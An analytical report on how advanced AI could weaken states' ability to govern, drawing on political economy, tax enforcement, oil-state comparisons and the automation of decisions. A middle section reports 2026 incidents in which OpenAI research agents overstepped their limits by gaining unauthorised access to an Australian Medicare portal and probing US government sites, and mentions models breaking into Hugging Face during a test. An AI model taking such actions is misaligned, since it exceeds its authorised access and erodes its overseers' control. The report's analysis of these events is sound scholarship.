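# How advanced AI could undermine state governability and international order

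## What makes a state governable and an international order stable

Some scholars and political leaders fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave governments unable to govern and make relations between states less stable. People and companies with powerful AI might outpace the public bodies that tax, police and regulate them, or a government with powerful AI might escape its citizens' control. States might also race for the technology, trust one another less and end up fighting over it. These fears draw on older ideas about what holds a state together and what keeps the peace among states that have no ruler above them.

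The systems at issue are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as writing and running code, with little human input. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Progress has been fast. In early 2025, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cited as a promising sign a leading model that solved 49% of the problems in a standard software engineering test. By late 2026, the best public models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, agents work together in large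 teams, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best downloadable models trail the leaders by only some months, so an ability that a few firms have today tends to spread.

### Governability, capacity and legitimacy

Governability is the degree to which public institutions can steer a society. It requires a state that can act, and people and firms that mostly comply. Kooiman's *Interactive Governance and Governability* divides it into the system to be governed, the governing system and the interactions between them, using fisheries as the example. The division is useful because a government can lose control even if it hasn't changed. If a fleet grows from twenty boats to two thousand, landing fish on any beach, the fishery becomes much harder to govern for a ministry with the same inspectors and laws.

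State capacity is the narrower concept of a government's ability to gather information, raise taxes, make decisions and enforce them. Researchers usually measure it by tax revenue. This ranges from close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe to less than 10% in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022, *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*). Tax revenue reflects more than administrative ability, because it also depends partly on how willing people are to pay. That willingness may depend on whether they think the state is legitimate or efficient.

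An authority is legitimate when those it governs accept that it has the right to rule. Legitimacy often goes with capacity, but a state can have one without the other. East Germany in 1989 had a large police force and files on millions of its citizens. It still had both when crowds stopped obeying that autumn, but the regime fell within months. After its 2005 election, Liberia had a president with a real mandate, but civil war had left the state so weak that it relied on thousands of United Nations peacekeepers to keep order.

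Governability is also different from democracy, which concerns how people choose and remove their rulers. Democracies can be hard to govern and autocracies can stay easy to govern for a long time, so governability doesn't guarantee good government. A measure that made a society perfectly governable might be disastrous for the people in it.

### The narrow corridor

*The Narrow Corridor*, a well-known 2019 book by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, describes two opposite ways a society can fail. It calls the state Leviathan, after the biblical sea monster that Thomas Hobbes used as an image of the state. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights, while a despotic Leviathan is too strong for society to restrain. Robinson told Prospect that the state dominates society in China, while society more or less dominates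 the state in Yemen or Lebanon. He and Acemoglu argue that liberty survives in the corridor between these conditions, where the state can act and society can still resist it.

On this view, people are no freer without a state. According to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, an article on the book, the two scholars argue that stateless societies often limit violence through restrictive customs, a "cage of norms". Such societies may also fight hard to stay as they are. When Prince Danilo of Montenegro tried to raise taxes in 1853, the clans revolted and three declared an independent state. A clansman killed him in 1860.

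The clearest explanation of why the corridor should be narrow comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model. An elite controls the state and invests in state capacity, *s*, while society invests in its own capacity to organise, *x*. The two sides then contest power, and the winner sets policy. In a simple version of the contest, the elite wins with probability *s*/(*s* + *x*), so a small increase in state capacity raises its chances at the rate *x*/(*s* + *x*)². If *s* is 4, the rate is 0.04 when *x* is 1, about 0.06 when *x* is 4, and 0.04 when *x* is 16. The elite therefore gains most from building up the state when society's capacity equals the state's. If society is much weaker, the elite is already likely to win, and if society is much stronger, the extra capacity changes little. The same arithmetic applies to society's investment in *x*.

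Evenly matched sides therefore keep investing, and both grow strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. When the sides are unevenly matched, the competition fades. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that capacity is hard to build at first and easier past a threshold. Britain, for example, had to train, pay and station excise officers around the country before its excise tax worked well, and expansion was easier after that. Under this assumption, a small early lead can become permanent.

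This leads to the surprising prediction that despotic states end up with less capacity than states that society keeps in check. As evidence, Acemoglu and Robinson compare tax revenue in 1860, which was about 5% of national income in Prussia and, by their estimate, about 10% in Switzerland. I would not rely on the Swiss figure.

They found no records of cantonal taxes from the period, so they worked backwards from a central-government figure of 1.8% and the ratio of local to federal taxes since 1965.

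The model's more important lesson for AI is that the same shock can have opposite effects, depending on where a country starts. On Acemoglu and Robinson's reading, the threat from the Habsburgs led the Swiss cantons to form a stronger confederation that remained accountable, while the Thirty Years' War moved Prussia towards despotism. Long wars with the Ottomans never produced a working state in Montenegro. If that is right, nobody can say in general whether a technology that strengthens the state is good or bad for liberty.

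Bullock and colleagues apply the framework to AGI, which they define as a system that does at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. A government that masters such a system could watch people cheaply, make society more legible (easier to observe and record) and automate public offices. This could leave control with very few people and move the state towards the despotic Leviathan. If AGI instead spreads faster among individuals and private groups than through government, the state could lose authority to them and drift towards the absent Leviathan.

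This argument describes mechanisms but offers no way to measure how close any country is to the edge. AI companies also fit it awkwardly, because the original model defines society's strength as the ability of citizens to act together. A company with a frontier AI model could weaken the state without increasing that ability.

### How railways and mass armies moved the balance

Technology has shifted the balance between state and society before. Until the railway, armies fed themselves largely from the land they crossed, which limited their size. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares the size of thirteen great powers' armies from 1600 to 2000. It finds a large jump after 1859, the year France first made major use of railways in war, and no clear jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars had credited with inventing the mass army.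 Railways made it feasible to put a tenth of a population in uniform. Governments that wanted armies of that size had to recruit from most of society, and ordinary men gained bargaining power as a result.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the idea of this bargain by checking whether countries with conscription were more likely to extend the vote. Their data cover 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and include 47 extensions. In a country without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription it was 2.3% in peacetime, a difference that could easily be chance, and 11.9% in wartime. Extensions of the vote to women alone showed no such link. This fits the idea of a bargain, because the states in the data hardly ever conscripted women. Britain introduced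 conscription during the First World War and gave all men the vote towards its end.

But conscription did not make a wider transition to democracy more likely. Aidt and Jensen (2014) offer a rival explanation for why the vote was extended. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, they found robust evidence that rulers extended the franchise when they feared revolution, and only some evidence that war prompted reform. Industrialization may have added to that fear. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and note that democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining.

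If AI lets states and firms do without many soldiers and workers, ordinary people could lose some of the leverage that won them these rights. But rights can evidently outlast that leverage, at least for some decades and while states still need their citizens' work and taxes. Mass armies declined after about 1970, and democracies that gave up conscription did not take back the vote. Onorato and colleagues link the decline to long-range precision weapons, though they attach more caveats to that result than to the one on railways.

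### Order without a world government

International order is the set of rules, institutions, balances of power and economic ties that make states' conduct towards one another fairly predictable. No police force or court has the kind of authority over states that national ones have over citizens, yet most states usually leave most of their neighbours alone.

Governability and international stability depend partly on sovereignty, the principle that each state has final authority over its own territory and that other states recognise that authority. Sovereignty lets governments know who may do what, and where. In practice, states share the work of ruling with others. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, describe governments that try to assert control over AI infrastructure while depending on private companies to supply it. They expect states and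 technology companies to both cooperate and come into conflict, but do not expect the companies to replace states.

A balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dictate to the rest. Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977) counts it among the institutions of international society, along with diplomacy, international law, war and the management of affairs by the great powers. Little (2014) explains in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society* that Bull thought the balance underpinned the other four. A state that could dictate to everyone would have little reason to negotiate, or to honour a treaty once it became inconvenient.

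Deterrence keeps a state from attacking when that state expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from the attack. The defender therefore needs forces that can survive a first strike, and it must convince the attacker that it would use them. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines so that they can still retaliate after a first strike. Because deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other's forces, a sudden change in technology can disrupt it by unsettling those beliefs before the forces themselves change.

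Trade gives states something to lose from a dispute, but also a way to hurt each other, as Srivastava and Bullock note of American export controls on semiconductors. Treaties put states' expectations of each other in writing.

The international order that the United States and its allies built after 1945, around open markets, multilateral institutions and liberal democracy, was already in trouble when AI arrived. Lake, Martin and Risse (2021), in *Challenges to the Liberal Order*, judged that internal and external pressures had left it more fragile than ever. This makes it harder to blame AI for new instability, since protectionism and rivalry between great powers would strain the order anyway.

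### How agreements bind states

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. For most important treaties, signing is only a first step, which obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. To join, the state must then ratify the treaty under its own constitution. In the United States the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty comes into force once it meets its own conditions, often a minimum number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, requires ratification by 44 named states. It has never come into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

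Governments that want something quicker than a treaty can issue a political declaration, which creates no legal duties. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they would work together on the risks. Declarations can still matter because they give governments shared language and make it more embarrassing to back out.

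A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and institutions but deliberately leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which each state may join or refuse. This worked well for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no binding cuts in ozone-depleting substances, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The approach worked less smoothly for climate change, where the United States ratified the framework convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding emissions targets.

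The main text of an arms-control treaty sets out the firm commitments, usually limits or bans on particular weapons. Many treaties also include verification, which lets each party check that the others comply. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned, an accusation Russia denied.

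Treaties on AI face a further difficulty because private companies build most frontier models, whereas missiles belonged to governments. A treaty ordinarily binds states, not companies, so a limit on training would apply to a laboratory only through the law of the country where it works. A government that cannot see what its companies are doing, or cannot make them stop, cannot keep a promise to limit training even if it intends to.

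## How governments could lose the ability to see, decide and enforce

A government that cannot see inside an AI laboratory may also lose track of who owes tax and which factories pollute. Ordinary failures like these could lead to the absent Leviathan that Bullock and colleagues fear, a state too weak to keep order. AI agents would produce more activity than officials can oversee, and would help people hide or complicate it. Events would move faster than official procedures, and private groups would gain abilities that once required a state. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and governments can use AI too.

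### Legibility and the arms race over it

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott popularised the idea of legibility, or how far a government can observe and record what people and organisations do. A government can't tax income it doesn't know about or conscript men whose names and ages it hasn't recorded. Governments therefore put a lot of work into land maps, company accounts, and registers of births and deaths. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from a printed catalogue, partly because officials could not tell people apart in their records.

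Scott was wary of legibility because plans based on a simplified picture of society often went badly. States simplified society to fit their forms because clerks could handle only so much detail. AI may loosen that limit, since a model that can read millions of contracts and invoices in their original formats doesn't require everyone to use the same form. A government could then see more of society while simplifying it less.

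The people a government watches would have the same AI tools it does. Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race" between those who use AI to make society more transparent and those who use it to stay opaque. AI could help people build intricate financial structures, communicate in ways that are hard to analyse, or create synthetic identities. The volume of activity by billions of agents might also hide a good deal, even if nobody intended it.

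Rich people and large companies have long paid lawyers and accountants to set up complicated financial arrangements. AI could make these cheap enough for small businesses. A plumber who now has one company and one bank account might have an AI agent run the business through thirty companies, perhaps all of them legal, and an auditor would have to work out how they fit together.

American tax audits suggest that complexity already protects people from enforcement. The Internal Revenue Service audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate. Bullock and colleagues attribute this partly to an automated system that targets these returns because they are simple enough for its rules. If AI agents made everyone's return as complex as a millionaire's, that system could audit few of them. But a more capable system could also audit the millionaire's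 return, and Bullock and colleagues hope that it would make enforcement fairer.

Digital money has also made payments easier to trace in some ways and harder in others. Electronic payments leave records that cash does not, and they have helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. Cryptocurrencies then gave money launderers a new option. Bitcoin's public ledger shows every transaction but lists addresses instead of names, so a government can have a complete record of payments and still not know whom to tax. AI agents could make this problem worse, because a government may see what an agent did without knowing who sent it.

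Governments have one large advantage over tax evaders because they write the rules. Many require employers to report wages and withhold the tax, so most workers have little chance to cheat, even where there are few auditors. A similar rule could require banks or AI companies to record whose AI agent made a payment. But a tax evader can start using a new tool the day it appears, while a ministry has to find a budget, run a tender and train its staff. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which side is ahead, and the answer probably differs between, say, payroll tax and offshore trusts.

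### More filings than inspectors can check

A simple example with invented numbers shows how volume alone can weaken enforcement. Suppose a regulator receives 1 million filings a year and checks 10,000 at random, so each has a 1% chance of being checked. A firm can gain $1,000 by lying in a filing. If every check uncovers the lie and the firm cares only about money, the fine must exceed $100,000 to deter it, because 1% of the fine must be more than $1,000.

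Now suppose AI agents make filings so easy to produce that 10 million arrive each year. The regulator still checks 10,000, so the chance of a check falls to 0.1% and the fine must exceed $1 million to deter cheating, even though firms are no less honest and inspectors work just as hard. If the regulator then uses its own AI to check 100,000 filings, the chance returns to 1% and a fine just above $100,000 is enough again.

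Raising the fine is a poor substitute for checking. A company with $200,000 in assets can lose no more than that, however large the fine, and a court may be reluctant to impose a $1 million penalty for a lie worth $1,000. Concealment also raises the required fine. If agents write filings so convoluted that a check uncovers only half of the lies, the fine doubles to $200,000, even for the regulator with AI.

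The example probably overstates the danger in some respects. Real regulators look first at suspicious filings rather than choosing at random, and many firms comply out of habit or concern for their reputation. More filings also don't necessarily increase the total gain from cheating. If firms spread the same business over ten times as many filings, the gain from each lie might fall to $100, and the old $100,000 fine would still be about enough to deter it. The problem is serious where agents create more opportunities to cheat as well as more filings.

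### Events that outrun official procedure

Official procedure usually relies on someone noticing an event, recognising what kind it is and telling the right office. The unusually full record of a 2026 incident in Australia shows how slow this can be.

On 19 June, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into medical spending, and it retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told reporters that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). This seems to be the first reported case of an agent breaking into a government site.

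Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began validating it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

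About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not tell the government for the first 83 days, and for up to 54 of those it had not recorded the breach. Faster work by officials could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay and for using a general mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

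The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then examined the government's own part. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that incident procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". In this case, a company's research tool had broken in while looking for statistics. Officials were unsure how new this was, so they did not consider the wider policy questions early on. The department also noted that AI developers have the best view of how their models behave, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of such incidents, with deadlines.

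This is good evidence that procedures can lag behind AI, but much weaker evidence that a state is losing its ability to govern. The portal held non-sensitive information, and investigators found no wider compromise of the agency's network. The government can also still find its own faults, publish them and change the law. Albanese ordered the review as soon as he made the breach public, and his government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

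Days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and data of the US Census Bureau. The access was unauthorised, but both agencies said it exposed no private data (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). OpenAI found no sign that its agents had entered SEC accounts or changed SEC data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

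OpenAI found this activity in a review of its own agents. In an independent investigation, Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. The department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also reported activity aimed at other federal agencies and at state government websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. This is an example of the legibility problem, because an agency can't complain to an agent's owner if nobody can identify the owner.

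The American cases are weak evidence of whether the US government can govern. The data that OpenAI's agents obtained were public, and the company said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, in which its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, called the incident "another example of a loss of human control" (Bacon, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*), but the control lost was OpenAI's over its agents, not the government's over the country.

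The cases suggest that officials depend heavily on the company for the facts. After OpenAI disclosed several earlier incidents in July, Casar, another member of Congress, asked it for the logs. He later wrote to the company that its response was "insufficient" and that it had failed to release the logs. But a letter from one congressman has little force, and states have stronger legal powers over AI companies.

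### Abilities that once needed a state

Breaking into many organisations at once used to take a team of skilled people, which relatively few groups could afford. If software can do much of the work, the police face more opponents who can do serious harm. Bullock and colleagues fear that malicious groups with widely available AGI could also undermine elections, manipulate public opinion or coordinate insurgencies.

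Cyberattacks are a likely starting point for such a spread. Bullock and colleagues mention an AI agent that found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Criminals could use that ability to break into systems, though software companies could use it to find and repair flaws first.

After the Medicare breach, PM&C also considered whether Australian agencies were preparing for AI to make cyber threats much worse. It found that basic security practices remain essential and that there is more reason to retire old technology and keep fewer systems on the open internet. These preparations are not evidence that the greater threat has arrived. The Australian and American cases are also poor evidence that criminals have gained the capabilities of an intelligence service, because the agents involved were doing research for OpenAI.

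The spread of these abilities need not threaten the state. Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations that use thousands of agents to coordinate people and other agents, and that might outcompete traditional hierarchies. Agents could also settle disputes without a court. Two neighbours who quarrel about noise, for example, might let their agents agree on a payment and a quiet hour. Economists call this a Coasean bargain, after Ronald Coase, and the time and expense of negotiating often prevent it. A government with fewer disputes to settle would have more time for other work, but it would lose authority if people also came to rely on private groups for protection, or if agents enforced illegal deals.

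### AI on the government's side

The main objection to these concerns is that AI may strengthen states more than it weakens them. Software can be easier to monitor and govern than people. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled through stop signs. Human drivers often do the same at empty junctions and officers seldom catch them, whereas one recall could correct every car that ran the software. If most AI agents run on a few companies' models, a government might change the behavior of millions of them with a single order. Freely downloadable models weaken this argument, because users can run and modify them without the developer's help.

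Better services might also help, since people may pay tax more willingly when they think the state is efficient. Employees of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, roughly a fifth of a working day, in a pilot of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's August 2025 announcement *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce*. But OpenAI sells the product, and the figure measures staff time, so it doesn't show whether queues got shorter or decisions improved. Adoption is growing. GSA, the agency that buys for much of the American government, agreed in 2026 to a 27-month deal for cheaper access to OpenAI's models.

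Governments could use AI to defend against automated attacks. In July, Australia's Secretaries' Digital and Data Committee (2026), a group of senior officials, noted that AI may help government security centres sort and prioritise cyber events faster. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later recommended greater use of AI in defence. But weeks after the committee met, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, urged care in deploying AI agents for cyber defence (GovTech Review, *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, 2026). OpenAI's models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

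Governments may also end up buying protection from the companies whose agents cause some of the trouble. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offers American public bodies extra help with cyber defence. It is dated 10 September, the day OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach arrived in Australia.

A government can detect fraud accurately and still do little to enforce the law against it. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) is a field evaluation of a machine-learning model that a tax department used to find bogus firms. These firms exist only on paper and typically sell invoices for goods that nobody delivered, so that real businesses can claim tax credits on purchases they never made. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. But according to Bullock and colleagues' summary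 of the result, the department followed up late and inconsistently, and had no clear process for tracking the model's flags and acting on them.

Suppose that 5% of the filings sent to the invented regulator contain a lie. At first, 10,000 checks uncover 500 lies, and the office has just enough staff to bring 500 cases a year. Filings then rise to 10 million, and AI lets the regulator make 100,000 checks. These uncover 5,000 lies, but the office can still bring only 500 cases. Since 500,000 filings are now false, the chance that a lie leads to a fine is 0.1%, and the fine must again exceed $1 million to deter lying. The regulator has paid for ten times as many checks but deters lying no better than it would have without AI.

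Evidence from one tax department is a narrow basis for a general rule, and that department's model only flagged firms. A newer AI agent could also log each flag, draft the notice and remind an official daily until someone acted. That might well fix a department that mainly lacked a process, but it would help less if officials were overworked or had taken bribes. The penalty is the hardest step to automate because closing a firm on a mistaken flag could ruin an honest business. Owners need a chance to object, and someone has to hear them. A government could clear the backlog by leaving the penalty decision to software as well, but its officials might then have little say over whom it punishes.

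## How automated government could slip from the control of citizens and officials

A tax office that lets software decide penalties gives up some control in return for speed. If a whole government did the same, people could lose control of it in three ways. Rulers might stop serving citizens because they no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Officials might delegate so many decisions that nobody could follow or reverse them, even if everyone meant well. Or a small group might seize power using AI systems that obey only its members. These problems need different remedies, because guarding against a coup would not help ministers understand automated decisions, and decisions they understood could still serve a ruler who didn't need voters.

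### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations have two reasons to look after ordinary people. People bring in money, usually through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government funded by taxes gains from good schools because educated workers earn more. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, schools would no longer pay for themselves. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse. They note that parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund the schools.

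The economist Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about elites in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that the fear of unrest that helped Europeans win the vote was partly a fear that riots and strikes would disrupt industry. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a clerk to keep his accounts, but an owner with capable AI and robots might need neither, and would then have no material interest in other people's health or education. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but bad enough to prepare for, and he allows that AI could instead bring abundance and freedom.

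AI could also weaken the threat of rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that governments are limited in how badly they can treat people because soldiers and police come from the population and sometimes refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken that limit, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. There is some evidence that surveillance has this effect. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China bought AI facial recognition after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it. We can't tell from this whether those governments went on to spend less on schools or hospitals.

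Rulers who have an incentive to neglect people won't necessarily act on it. Drago and Laine answer that competition between states tends to favor the societies that fight and produce best. They give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could have the best weapons. Iron later let rulers arm much more of the population, and power spread. This argument resembles the one about railways and mass armies, and it has the same weakness, since democracies kept the vote after they gave up conscription.

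### A full treasury and weaker taxpayers

The loss of leverage could happen without a budget crisis. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that an economy produces an income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24 in total. If AI then takes over enough work to cut labour's share to 40% while total income stays at 100, the government collects 12 from workers and 9 from owners, or 21 in total.

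Growth of just over 14% would make up the loss, since 21% of 114.3 is 24. If the economy grew by half, revenue would reach 31.5. Workers as a group would still earn 60 and pay 18, but they would supply only 57% of revenue instead of 75%. The finance minister would have almost a third more to spend and less reason to worry about workers.

Workers would lose some of their leverage over the government as the economy automated. If a strike wiped out a tenth of wages, the government would lose 7.5% of its revenue in the original economy and about 6% in the larger, more automated one. The difference could be greater in practice, because a strike in the original economy would also idle machines and offices, which could raise the loss to as much as 10%, while automated factories could keep running.

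The starting point is realistic for the United States, where Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share has been around 60% for more than a century. But Carvalho writes that the share fell dramatically as companies moved manufacturing abroad and unions lost power. Even so, a drop to 40% would be far outside anything the United States has experienced.

White-collar employment gives an earlier and less certain signal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This fits the first step of the argument, in which employers need fewer people, but it concerns one age group in some occupations. It doesn't show that labour's share of national income has fallen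 or that politicians have begun to ignore young graduates.

A government can also tax capital more heavily. In the example, raising the rate on capital from 15% to 20% restores revenue to 24 without any growth. Carvalho expects practical problems, especially outside the United States. An AI company could put a regional headquarters in a tax haven and have it charge the other branches for using the company's technology, so that it reported little profit in the countries where its customers were. A rich family might avoid the market altogether. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays taxes and hires cooks and gardeners. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be few sales or wages to tax.

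The family with robots illustrates a different danger from the intelligence curse. If many rich families did the same, the state could run out of money and drift towards the absent Leviathan. In the tax example, the state has plenty of money and needs its citizens less, which is closer to the despotic Leviathan.

Higher taxes on capital would also do more for the budget than for citizens' leverage. At the 20% rate, half of the revenue in the example comes from owners. Carvalho predicts that governments would have to make a deal with the AI industry to shift taxes towards companies and capital, and that the industry would gain a say in how the money was spent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, therefore urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to help people. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would make the state more dependent on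 AI for revenue. To protect citizens, a law would also have to give them a claim on the money that later governments could not easily remove.

### What oil states suggest

Oil states offer the closest real comparison because much of their income doesn't depend on what most citizens earn. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 75% in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Drago and Laine suggest that a shift towards the oil states' pattern would show the intelligence curse taking hold. Such a shift is a poor warning sign on its own, because Norway's people have benefited enormously from oil.

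Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a large literature which holds that oil makes states more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies and suffer civil conflict. Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) estimated oil's effect on democracy from oil discoveries, since the amount of oil underground depends on geology, not on who governs. The estimates imply that discovering 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades.

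*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) reached the opposite conclusion, finding no link between dependence on oil and minerals and either the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to it. Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself as its resource dependence changed between 1800 and 2006. This avoids the problem that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, any of which might explain why only one is a democracy.

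Andersen and Ross then re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign-owned firms used to take much of the oil income, and that governments in developing countries captured it only after the upheavals of the 1970s. If so, the curse depends on who gets the money. Most countries have no frontier AI company to tax, so they may resemble the oil producers of the 1950s, with much of the AI income going abroad.

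The dispute is mainly about whether oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies, while the fear about AI is that existing democracies will decay. The evidence on how oil affects existing democracies is more reassuring. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy avoided this harm. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. In a model summarised by Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction are more likely to avoid the resource curse, though a shock can still push a healthy, diversified economy into a trap that is hard to leave.

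Dictatorships with similar oil income can also treat people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Each country had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The token tax paper is therefore wrong to put Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

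Eibl and Hertog's work suggests that credible threats of revolt push autocrats to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would protect people from the intelligence curse, because a ruler with advanced AI could detect plots early and defeat an uprising with cheap drones. They also point out that oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies, and that oil runs out. Comparing AI to oil may therefore understate the danger from AI.

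The best reply to this argument is that governments also listen to people other than workers and taxpayers. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve as soldiers, yet politicians in rich democracies seek their support because they vote. Courts protect even people who pay no tax. But elections and court rulings work only if losing incumbents leave office and officials carry out the rulings. Both depend on many people who would refuse to go along with open cheating. Votes and courts could therefore protect citizens long after they had lost their economic leverage, as long as people still ran enough of the state.

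### Decisions that nobody can follow or reverse

Kulveit and colleagues describe how officials could hand over the running of the state to AI without anyone trying to take it from them. Politicians begin by asking AI which laws to pass. Later they rely on it to draft the laws, and eventually to tell them what the existing law is. Each step may improve the service, and a government that refuses may fall behind its rivals. Elections continue and ministers still sign the papers, but they understand little of what they sign. Any review of the AI's work may depend on more AI.

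Bullock and colleagues examine this problem in individual decisions, whole agencies and democratic input. They draw on scholarship about older, narrower AI that recommends fully automating a decision only if it is clear, repeatable and fairly simple. AGI would make that rule harder to maintain because it could also exercise judgment. Bullock and colleagues imagine a policy analyst's job in which one AI agent reads licensing rules, another checks case law and a third contacts outsiders for information. A human administrator then approves or rejects the combined recommendation.

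Human approval of AI decisions may provide little control if officials have too many cases to review. A benefits office that decides a million cases a year would need about 104 officials, each working 1,600 hours, to spend ten minutes on each case. If AI prepared every decision and the office kept ten people to approve them, each case would get just under a minute. By law, a human might still make every decision, but the official couldn't check much more than the name and the amount.

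Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong even with very simple software. Between 2015 and 2019, the agency now called Services Australia used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the software often had only a yearly figure from the tax office, which it spread evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The agency then demanded repayment and left recipients to prove the debt wrong.

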